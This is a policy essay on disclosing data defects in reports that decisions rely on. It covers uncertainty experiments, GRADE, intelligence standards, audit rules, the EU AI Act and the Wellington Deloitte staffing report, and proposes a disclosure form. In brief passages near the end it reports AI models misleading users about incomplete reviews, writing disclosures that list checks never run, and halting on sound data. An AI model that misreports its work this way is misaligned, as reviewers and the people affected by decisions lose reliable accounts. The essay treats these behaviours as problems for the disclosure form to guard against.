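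### Three kinds of doubt

A reader can doubt a figure for several different reasons.

| Kind of doubt | What could be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | By chance, the sample differs from the whole group | "52 percent of staff want to move office, plus or minus 3 points" |
| Data quality | The records are old, incomplete or mistaken | "The payroll is from 2023 and may include people who have left" |
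| Model confidence | The model's answer is wrong, by the model's own estimate | "98 percent sure that the file lists 1,200 people" |

A payroll is a full count, so a total taken from it has no sampling error. The usual formula for a margin of error would give zero even if half the people on the list no longer worked there.

Suppose an AI-written report based on a three-year-old file contains the sentence "We are 98 percent confident that the council employs 1,200 people." If the 98 percent is the model's confidence in its own answer, it may cover only whether the model read the file correctly. The sentence doesn't mention the file's age, and most readers would assume that the 98 percent accounts for that too.

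*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "direct" uncertainty, which is doubt about a number itself, from "indirect" uncertainty, which is doubt about the evidence behind it. Source defects mostly cause indirect uncertainty, but most experiments on trust have tested direct uncertainty.

### Official figures without error ranges

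In early 2019, UK unemployment was 119,000 lower than a year before, with a 95 percent margin of error of 96,000, so the real fall could have been as small as 23,000 or as large as 215,000. This example comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020).

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised government agencies for publishing such figures without a range, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". According to Manski (2014), US agencies give employment, household income and GDP as single numbers and barely mention error in their news releases. In their technical publications, they acknowledge sampling error and also "nonsampling error", which covers everything else, such as missing answers, but they don't measure how large the nonsampling errors are.

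In *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics*, Manski (2015) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Transitory uncertainty shrinks as more data arrive, as when an agency revises an early GDP estimate. Permanent uncertainty remains because some people never answer the survey. Conceptual uncertainty concerns what a statistic should measure, and Manski's example is adjusting employment figures for the time of year. The Wellington headcount had transitory uncertainty, because a newer payroll would have replaced the old figures. It arguably also had conceptual uncertainty, because someone had to decide whether a vacant post counts as staff.

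When a household leaves a question blank, the US Census Bureau usually copies the answer from a similar household, without knowing how close the copy is to the truth. In a VoxEU column, Manski describes an alternative that makes no assumptions about the missing answers. An agency would calculate the result for every value those answers could take, then publish the lowest and highest results.

The invented hospital from the previous section can show how this works. Its waiting list has 23,400 patients, of whom 2,900 have no start date. Suppose 8,200 of the other 20,500, or 40 percent, have waited more than 18 weeks. If *p* is the share among patients with dates and *m* is the share of patients without them, the share for the whole list lies between

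*p*(1 − *m*) and *p*(1 − *m*) + *m*

This gives a range from 35 percent, if none of the undated patients have waited that long, to 47 percent, if all of them have. The range is always as wide as the share of missing records, so a longer list with the same share of gaps would give an equally wide range. The hospital could narrow the range by finding out when some of the 2,900 joined. But the method treats every recorded date as correct, so it doesn't account for the 18-month-old file.

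### Whether caveats destroy trust

Officials and scientists often worry that readers will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only a figure, such as a UK unemployment total of 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

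The table gives the combined results of the four experiments in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium.

| Effect compared with the figure alone | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

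The effect of a range on trust in the source could easily be due to chance. The pattern also held for migration, a contested subject. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less overall, but a range or caveat affected them no differently from anyone else.

A test on the live BBC News website in October 2019 gave similar results. Some of the 1,531 participants read that unemployment was 3.9 percent, and others read "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but did not significantly affect trust in the figure or the statisticians. These readers had agreed to take a survey and already rated the statisticians highly, so a more hostile audience might react differently.

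Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 with 10,519 people in 12 countries. They used an estimate that 17 percent of people aged 70 to 80 with COVID-19 needed hospital care, with a range of 10 to 34 percent. On a seven-point scale, giving the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, and a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement significantly lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

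An organisation therefore has little reason to fear that a range will ruin its reputation. It's less clear that the ranges helped readers much, because readers should trust a weak number less. A figure of 17 percent that could be as high as 34 is very uncertain, yet the range raised people's ratings of its uncertainty by only 0.17 points out of seven. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in the UK, adding a range did not make the number seem more uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the width of a range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed.

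When a caveat doesn't lower readers' trust, they may have accepted it or not taken it in. Researchers can't tell which from trust ratings alone.

### GRADE ratings of medical evidence

GRADE is a widely used system in medicine for reporting indirect uncertainty. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical research, has adopted it. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024, *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*). Evidence from randomised trials starts as high, and evidence from other studies of treatments starts as low (Guyatt et al., *Core GRADE 4*).

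Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, unexplained disagreement between studies, evidence that addresses a somewhat different question, too wide a range of possible effects, and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. They must state which reason applies. Schünemann and colleagues illustrate this with a review of compression stockings on long flights.

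| Outcome | With stockings | Certainty | Reason for lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein clots without symptoms | 1 per 1,000 people instead of 10 | High | None |
| Clots in surface veins | 6 per 1,000 instead of 13 (range 2 to 15) | Moderate | The range includes a small increase |
| Swelling, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 4.7 points lower (range 4.5 to 4.9) | Low | Nobody had validated the measure, and the assessment was not blinded |

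Swelling has a very narrow range but the lowest rating. A reader who saw only the range would think the result was very solid, but the doubt is about how the researchers measured swelling. A staffing total from unreliable payroll records has the same problem.

Reviewers don't always agree on the ratings. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, one reviewer worked with each of three colleagues. The pairs' agreement beyond chance averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.5 to 1, where 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single team.

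Members of the public do respond to ratings of evidence quality. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed people a graphic in which eye protection cut the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16 to 5.5 percent. In the second of two experiments, 1,191 people saw the graphic with the evidence labelled high quality, labelled low quality, or not labelled. Average trust in the information, out of seven, was 4.68 with the high label, 4.07 with the low label and 4.48 with none.

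The difference between the high label and no label could be due to chance, so people who saw no label responded much as if the evidence were good. This matters for masking because it suggests that readers don't treat silence about data quality as neutral. Another explanation, from Schneider and colleagues, is that people assume middling quality and react more strongly to bad news than to good. On either account, an organisation that omits a deserved "low" label gets more trust than it would with the label.

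The low label reduced trust by a quarter of a standard deviation compared with no label, a noticeable but modest drop. Its effect on people's plans was less consistent. In the first experiment, people who saw the low label were less inclined to wear eye protection than those who saw the high one, but the second experiment showed no significant difference.

Admitting a specific weakness may even make readers trust the source more. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which students read news articles about cancer research. They rated the researchers as more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the researchers acknowledged the limitations of their work. Kerr and colleagues never found such a gain, perhaps because a sentence like "it could be somewhat higher or lower" doesn't show that the writer knows what in particular might be wrong.

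### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies have rules for expressing doubt because they once failed to do it well. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required the agencies to explain the uncertainty in their judgments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set out how to do this in a directive, ICD 203. The version described here is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments.

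ICD 203 separates likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, the strength of the basis for that judgment. It gives each likelihood term a fixed range, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely" and 80 to 95 percent for "very likely." Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. In a council report, this might read: "The parks department is likely to overspend this year. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because the payroll data stop in March."

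Analysts must also explain what causes the uncertainty, such as old information, and how much a judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should identify what new evidence would change the judgment.

ODNI's companion directive, ICD 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), requires analysts to describe a source's quality, preferably in the main text, when it bears on a particular judgment. They must also do so when the information in a source is much older than the source itself. A rule like this would have suited the Wellington league tables, which contained figures from 2021 to 2023. ODNI also encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which really corroborate each other. But agencies remove the sourcing information before they release a report to the public.

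Fixed meanings only help if readers know them. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reanalysed an experiment from *Verbal probabilities*. In that experiment, 924 people read statements from intelligence reports and gave the range of probabilities they thought a word meant. Each person's score was the share of their range that fell inside the official one. Someone who thought "likely" meant 50 to 75 percent would score 80 percent, because 20 of those 25 points fall within the official range of 55 to 80 percent.

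| How readers saw the official meaning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 51% |
| In a table behind a link | 60% |
| By moving the cursor over the word | 60% |
| In brackets after the word, as in "likely [55–80%]" | 82% |

A glossary therefore helped a little, but numbers in the sentence helped much more. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports similar problems with the words climate scientists use. Readers took words for high probabilities to mean lower ones than intended, and words for low probabilities to mean higher ones.

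Confidence levels have caused more trouble. In a paper written in 2019 and released under freedom of information law, the National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) found that agencies used different criteria for "high", "moderate" and "low", and that analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. Senior officials found the statements confusing, and the rule about separate sentences did not fix this. Confidence and likelihood also overlap. NIU gives the example of an analyst who has low confidence in the judgment that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. This makes no sense, because an analyst with weak evidence shouldn't be almost certain.

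It is also hard to judge whether a report follows the standards. For *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues trained 15 people with postgraduate experience in the arts and humanities to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater was 0.37, which counts as poor. It rose to 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all 15. Professional evaluators might do better, but real reports are also harder to judge. If an organisation has one manager check its reports for adequate caveats, the verdict will probably depend heavily on who that manager is.

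### How sure an AI answer sounds

Readers of an AI answer can often judge how sure the model is only from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared three models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The models' confidence generally predicted their accuracy better than people's confidence did.

The researchers then selected explanations to match each model's confidence in its answer. This narrowed the gap for all three models but did not generally close it. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for that improvement was very strong in two of the three experiments and moderate in the third.

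Hedged wording can help readers when it matches how likely the model is to be right. But a model that reads an old payroll correctly has good reason to be confident about what the payroll contains, so its wording may not warn readers that the payroll is out of date. In Besanson's stock-ordering experiment, the models' expressions of doubt identified bad data no better than chance. Better hedging could even make errors from a bad source more convincing, if readers learned that the model's confident statements were usually right.

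A report can avoid this by separating the two claims: "This total matches the payroll file. The file dates from 2023." The model or ordinary software can check the first sentence, but the date in the second has to come from the file's metadata.

### Warnings that readers can act on

Another common objection to caveats is that readers ignore them, which is true of some caveats. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, readers found a fall in unemployment of "an estimated 116,000" no more uncertain than a fall of 116,000. RNZ left the words "staff estimate" out of its story about Wellington's contracts, but this may have made less difference to readers than it seems. The small print in Deloitte's report was longer, but it didn't identify any particular figure for council officers to check.

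Other warnings did affect readers. The low-quality label reduced trust in the eye protection figures, and Atlassian's "Early Draft" label, together with a request for feedback, made reviewers more willing to criticise. None of these experiments tested whether a warning improved a real decision.

The best-tested advice is to put numbers in the sentence that makes the claim. The support for naming the exact weakness is more indirect. Vague sentences did poorly, and scientists who admitted limitations got better ratings. Readers also can't check a problem that isn't named.

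ICD 203 requires, in some form, that writers tell readers what the uncertainty could change, but there is less evidence for this practice. The best argument for it is that people barely reacted when a range doubled in width. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that, without context, participants may not have known whether a range was large or small. Stating the threshold at which a conclusion would change would give readers that context.

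Suppose a council plans to cut 20 posts from a department because a report counted 60 more staff there than a benchmark allows, but 45 of the posts counted have no named occupant. The report could include this statement: "The department has between 15 and 60 more staff than the benchmark allows, because 45 of the posts counted may be vacant. If more than 40 are vacant, the excess is smaller than the proposed cut of 20." A councillor who reads this knows to ask, before the vote, how many of the 45 posts are vacant. If the council planned to cut only 10 posts, the missing names would not affect the case for the cut, because the excess would be at least 15 even if all 45 posts were vacant.

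## What a disclosure requirement should contain

A council doesn't need a law to warn readers that 45 of the posts in a headcount may be vacant. But an organisation that has written or paid for a report may not want to weaken it, so good warnings will probably stay rare unless somebody requires them. Some existing rules make professionals check source data, and others make organisations disclose that they used AI. The UK's code for official statistics comes closest to making publishers tell readers what is wrong with their data, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary staffing review.

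### Audit rules in the United States

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for auditors of US public companies. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, requires an auditor who relies on a company's own records to test whether they are accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over them. Asking the company's staff is not enough by itself, and an auditor cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind.

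A newer paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information that the company received from outside, such as purchase orders. The auditor must find out where the information came from and what the company did to it, then test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. The paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for a company whose year starts in January, it first applies to the 2026 accounts. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) has already relaxed the requirement by letting an auditor skip the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that changes have made the information unreliable.

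An auditor who applied this paragraph to the Wellington league tables would have had to ask where the numbers came from, and would probably have noticed their dates. The test for changes would not have helped on its own, because an unaltered copy of an old figure passes it.

AS 1105 covers defects in source data whether or not anyone used AI. But it sets rules for what auditors check, not for what they tell readers about individual records. It also applies to company audits rather than consultants' reports for councils.

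### The UK code for official statistics

The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0*, which replaced an earlier edition in October 2025, requires producers of official statistics to follow ten standards and, for the first time, publish a statement of how they comply. According to the *Government response to the independent review of the UK Statistics Authority*, the code also calls on producers to "explain quality issues".

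In its statement, DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, commits to identifying any "potential bias, uncertainty or limitation in the source data" and to explaining the effect of data limitations in the release or its user guide. The department also uses language models to capture publicly available data, and says that all its data go through validation and consistency checks. According to another UK government statement, on qualification statistics, most of the figures come from systems that awarding organisations use to run their qualifications. Staff therefore look for the caveats that come with data collected for another purpose, which is the right approach to any institutional data.

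The code's duty covers source defects regardless of who or what wrote the text, but the code is voluntary outside official statistics. *Transition Guidance* (2025), from the UK statistics regulator OSR, says people can apply the code's general principles to management information and in commercial settings, so a consulting firm could adopt them for a staffing review. A compliance statement is only a promise about a producer's methods, and doesn't show that a particular release contains the right warning.

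### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's strictest duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems, are not yet in force. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment, education and essential services. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

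Even when these duties apply, they mostly won't cover the data in a report. Article 10 sets quality standards for the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system. A payroll given to a finished model is "input data", which the Act defines separately as the data from which a system produces its output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system and controls its input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It doesn't mention whether the data are current or require the organisation to tell a report's readers about defects.

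The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page makes the article look broader than it is. It says that data sets must be "free of errors", while the law says "to the best extent possible, free of errors". It also says that the requirements apply to all data sets used in high-risk systems. The page warns that its summaries are not binding, but a payroll manager who read only the summary could wrongly conclude that the article covers the payroll.

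Article 13 of the AI Act requires a system's provider to give its customers instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and, where appropriate, the input data the system needs. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Neither article requires the customer to pass any of this information on to readers. Both appear in full in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

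Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk AI system helps to make decisions about them. Under this rule, an employee could learn that AI had assessed their job without learning that it had used a three-year-old job description. A model that only drafts a report on total headcount may not count as high-risk, in which case the rule wouldn't apply.

### Labels that disclose only the use of AI

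News Wire's *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report were* (2026) reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, or about 22 percent of its fee, for the Australian welfare report. The corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI system. That disclosure gives readers a reason to check the citations, but no information about the quality of any government records behind the report.

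The News Wire story has the same kind of label, a note at the end that AI wrote it. The story says that Deloitte took old staff figures from the Taxpayers' Union "rather than from the council itself", but omits that the Union had got them from the council. The label is accurate, but it doesn't help readers find this omission, which a human journalist could also have made.

### A proposed form

The following form is a new proposal, not an existing standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It covers a report's main figures, meaning the few numbers that a decision depends on. For each one, the report would state:

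1. where the figure came from and the date it describes
2. which checks someone ran on the data, and which relevant checks nobody ran
3. every known defect that affects the figure
4. how much of the figure rests on flagged records
5. how far the conclusion could move under plausible corrections, and when the decision would change
6. what the model or analyst read and what they skipped
7. who verified the figure and what they compared it with

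A disclosure has to give the date each figure applies to, because a file saved yesterday can contain staff numbers from 2021. Dates take little effort to keep, and in Murshed's tests they greatly helped models identify current facts.

The list of checks that nobody ran may be the most useful entry, because a writer can include it even when nobody has noticed a defect. A councillor who reads "We did not compare this total with the current payroll" can ask for that comparison. The list also corrects the impression that data are fine if no problems are mentioned. In the eye protection experiment, readers trusted unlabelled evidence about as much as evidence labelled high quality.

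A report should disclose each known defect beside the figures it affects, because general caveats lowered trust in the source without identifying a problem. The disclosure form should not include an overall grade such as "moderate confidence", because US intelligence analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default.

The case for stating the flagged share rests more on arithmetic than on experiments with readers. In the earlier reconstruction of the Wellington figures, doubtful posts made up a much larger share of the excess than of the headcount. Lineage labels make it possible to calculate the flagged share, but the report has to state it for the number the decision is based on. The fifth entry is included because readers barely reacted when researchers doubled the width of a range. A threshold, such as "the case for 20 cuts fails if more than 40 posts are vacant", shows them what the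 range means for the decision.

A record of what the model read should come from the software's log. The model's own account is poor evidence, because models in the OverclaimBench tests usually misled the user about reviews they had left incomplete.

Besides naming the verifier, the entry should state whether that person did the calculation before seeing the draft. Someone who only matched the figures to the spreadsheet they came from has checked only that they were copied correctly, and the VADE experiment suggests that redoing an analysis exposes defects that reading it misses.

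### The Wellington headcount

This is how the form could look for Deloitte's headcount, using what was public by September 2026.

| Entry | Wellington headcount |
|---|---|
| Main figure | Deloitte reported 330 more staff than the benchmark allows. The council's corrected but provisional figure is 284. |
| Sources and dates | Some staff numbers describe 2021 to 2023 and came from the Taxpayers' Union's league tables. No full list of sources and dates is public. |
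| Checks | The council later found errors in the data and assumptions. Deloitte has not published the checks it ran before release. |
| Known defects | Deloitte counted vacant roles as well as current employees, used old figures, costed everyone at a full-time salary and treated roles with "project" in the title as duplicates. |
| Share resting on flagged data | Unknown. It is 14 percent of the 330 if the whole correction came from vacancies. |
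| Range of the conclusion | Unknown. The 284 does not allow for other assumptions that may be wrong. |
| Still untested | Whether the benchmark suits a city with Wellington's services and daytime population. |
| What the model read and skipped | Unknown. Deloitte has not said which parts AI wrote or which files it used. |
| Verification | Deloitte says a human has to sign off its findings, but not what that person compared them with. |

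The council has rejected the figure of 330, and further corrections could take the excess below 284 or back above it, so the two figures are not the ends of a margin of error.

The benchmark could matter much more than the vacancies. The PSA says it ignores city safety programmes and work on homelessness, as well as social housing. The published percentages imply a benchmark of about 1,454 staff. If the ignored services justify 5 percent more staff, the excess falls from 284 to about 211. At 10 percent it falls to about 139, and at just under 20 percent it disappears. Nobody has published evidence for any of these adjustments, but a councillor deciding on job cuts should know how much the excess depends on them.

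Direct questions have not produced an account of AI use in the report. *Mayor* (Wong, 2026) reports that the mayor's office responded to a request for comment by pointing to the council paper on the report's errors. The details reported from that paper concern data and assumptions, not what a model did.

This version relies on hindsight. Deloitte may not have known in November 2025 that its total included vacancies, so an honest form might not have listed them as a defect. But the years covered by the league tables were known, so Deloitte could have written: "Some staff numbers date from 2021 to 2023. We have not compared the total with the council's current payroll." Making that comparison would have given Deloitte a good chance of finding the vacancies before release.

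### When the form applies and where it appears

The form should apply when an organisation uses a report to decide about jobs, benefits, care or public money. Most internal summaries would be exempt. The organisation that relies on the report should be responsible for the form, and its contract with a consultant should require the consultant to supply the entries. A council could add this requirement to its next contract without new legislation.

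Any threshold for jobs should count everyone whose role is at stake, not the net change. When Wellington City Council cut a net 47 jobs in September 2026, it abolished 141 roles and created 94, according to the PSA. A rule that applied to net losses of 50 or more would not have covered that decision.

Each time a figure appears, its most important warning should be in the same sentence or the next one. The full disclosure should follow the report's summary. Deloitte's advice not to rely on its assumptions was in the fine print, and the Taxpayers' Union later quoted the savings without it. If a warning is in the same sentence as the figure, a journalist or lobbyist can still leave it out of a quotation, but would have to do so on purpose.

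In the example of the invented hospital, the waiting list includes an 18-month-old file, and the board will open another clinic only if more than 20,000 people are waiting. The summary could read: "The list has 23,400 patients, but 8,100 come from an 18-month-old file. If more than 3,400 of them no longer need treatment, the list is too short to justify the clinic." This calculation ignores patients who have joined since the file was made, so the full form would list their absence as a known defect.

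### How an auditor samples the forms

An organisation could easily fill in disclosure forms that nobody reads, so an auditor needs to check some of them against the working files. AS 1105 warns that results from items picked for a particular feature, such as size, can't represent the rest. The auditor could therefore check every report behind a very large decision and a random sample of the others.

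If a share *f* of the forms contains a false entry, the chance that a random sample of *n* forms includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If one form in ten is false, an auditor who checks 29 forms has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one, compared with only 41 percent for an auditor who checks five. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false entry.

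For each sampled report, the auditor would recalculate one main figure from the saved data, then trace some of the underlying records to and from source documents, as GAO does. The auditor would also compare the software's log with the form's account of what the model read. Forms that list no known defects need as much attention as the others, because a report with a hidden defect will often have such a form.

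A form can be wrong because its author lied or was careless, or because nobody could have found the defect with the checks listed. The auditor should report these cases separately. If an organisation treats every error found later as misconduct, staff will learn to write vague forms.

A contract should also give an independent auditor access to the data, calculations and logs from the start. In August 2026, a Canadian watchdog said it could not investigate Deloitte's use of AI in a C$1.6 million government report (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI in $1.6M*). The same story reported that Deloitte had helped prepare the government's response to the newspaper's own investigation.

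### Cost and legal risk

Meeting these requirements takes time, and a rough calculation with invented numbers shows when it is worth it. In the worked example at the start, the AI hid a material defect in 119 of 1,000 reports. Suppose a disclosure form costs $5,000 per report and exposes a third of those defects, or about 40. Each exposed defect then costs $125,000, which is too much for a monthly summary but could be cheap for a staffing review. At Deloitte's average saving per post, the 46-post difference between 330 and 284 accounts for about $4.7 million of the savings it claimed.

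Experience with other rules suggests that unclear requirements make compliance more burdensome. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges that late technical standards and late national arrangements made the AI Act more burdensome than expected. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for US audit firms, made a similar complaint about paragraph .10A in a letter to the board, arguing that conversations with the board's staff were not enough and that firms needed published guidance or an amendment (CAQ, 2025). The firms subject to each rule had an interest in lighter requirements, but a regulator could meet much of the complaint by publishing completed examples before a form becomes compulsory.

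Lawyers may also tell a firm not to list defects, because someone who loses a job could use the list against the firm. A firm might stop checking its data so that it has nothing to disclose. The entry for missing checks makes this less attractive, because the firm would have to publish which checks it had not done. Clients could also agree not to penalise a firm for defects it disclosed accurately. The PCAOB's policy statement is a limited precedent, since the board told auditors in advance which omission it would not treat as a breach. This protection should not cover the advice, so a firm that admits the payroll data is unreliable and still recommends 330 dismissals should have to defend that recommendation.

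### Boilerplate and too many warnings

Firms may fill the form with sentences such as "data may contain errors". A sentence should not count as an entry if it would be equally true of any other report. Deloitte's report on Wellington gives general advice to validate the assumptions, which could apply to almost anything, but its line on contracts, which Wellington City Council later quoted, identifies the source of a particular number with the words "staff estimate".

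If a third party attaches disclaimers to its evidence, AS 1105 requires the auditor to evaluate how they affect the evidence's reliability. This rule is also useful for people who receive boilerplate. Before presenting the 330 figure to councillors, a council officer who followed it would have asked Deloitte which assumptions needed validating.

Specific warnings can also become a nuisance if there are too many. A long staffing review may contain 200 figures, and if one in ten has a known defect, readers would face 20 warnings. The form avoids most of this by covering only the figures that a decision depends on, perhaps three or four. Warnings about the rest can go in an appendix. The author still decides which figures matter and could leave out an awkward one, so the auditor should start from the decision and work out which figures it needed, instead of accepting the author's list.

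### False disclosures and exempt reports

A model that writes a false account of its work can also write a false disclosure. It may list a check that it never ran, or write "no problems found" where nothing was checked. Software should therefore fill in the dates, the flagged share and the list of files from its own records, and leave blank any field it has no record for. A named person should complete the rest. Logs can show that a model opened a file, but not that it interpreted the contents correctly.

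Asking a model to look for defects may also cause false alarms. When Peng and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that stopping at a failed check was acceptable, it also stopped more often on sound data. An organisation should test its disclosure form on payrolls with and without errors before relying on the entries.

Consultants could reasonably complain if the form applied only to AI-written reports, because human analysts leave out defects too. Brodeur and colleagues' human-only teams missed most of the known errors. An exemption for human-written reports would also be hard to enforce. Many reports mix human and AI work, and outsiders may be unable to tell how much a model wrote, as in Wellington, so a firm could avoid the form by describing its report as human work.

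The fair rule is to base the disclosure requirement on the decision the report informs, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Human analysts have no automatic log of what they read, so their entry on this would be shorter and less reliable. An organisation could reduce this small inequality, which mostly favours people, by asking analysts to keep their working spreadsheets.

### Other ways to deal with bad data

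Disclosure doesn't improve the data, so other measures may do more good for the same money. Those measures differ in which of the Wellington errors they would have exposed.

| Measure | Staff figures from 2021 to 2023 | Vacancies counted as people |
|---|---|---|
| The form | Exposed by the dates | Suggested by a missing check |
| Recalculating from Deloitte's inputs | Missed | Missed |
| Recounting from current staff records | Exposed | Exposed if the records mark vacancies |
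| Publishing the working files | Exposed if someone reads the dates | Exposed if someone compares the files with the payroll |
| Repairing the council's records | Missed if the analyst uses an old copy | Prevented only if the records caused the confusion |

AS 1105 distinguishes recalculation, which checks the arithmetic, from reperformance, which means independently carrying out a procedure again. Recalculating Deloitte's subtraction would have produced 330 again. Recounting the staff from current records is closer to reperformance, and for a single important figure it is better than disclosure because it can correct the number. But a recount takes more work, requires someone with access to the records, and leaves other questions open, such as whether the benchmark is fair.

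Publishing the working files lets outsiders test a report without relying on its author's description, though this helps only if someone checks them. Published calculations might have shown whether many of the DOGE grant savings that GAO could not verify were real. Coding agents now make such checks easier for a journalist or a union. However, a payroll contains personal data, and removing the names may not hide people's identities if, for example, a department has only one climate adviser. Councils could publish totals and formulas and give the full records only to an auditor.

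Repairing the data has the most lasting benefit, because every later report can use the corrected records. But it is slow, as the Pentagon's long run of failed audits suggests, and councils can't postpone every budget until their records are accurate. Perfect payroll records also would not have helped an analyst in Wellington who took old staff numbers from a lobby group's website.

The form can help an organisation decide which data to repair first. Suppose 45 posts have no named occupant. If the planned cut is safe even with all 45 vacant, checking them can wait. If the decision would change once 41 are vacant, the council should delay the vote for the day or two it takes to ask the department which posts are filled.
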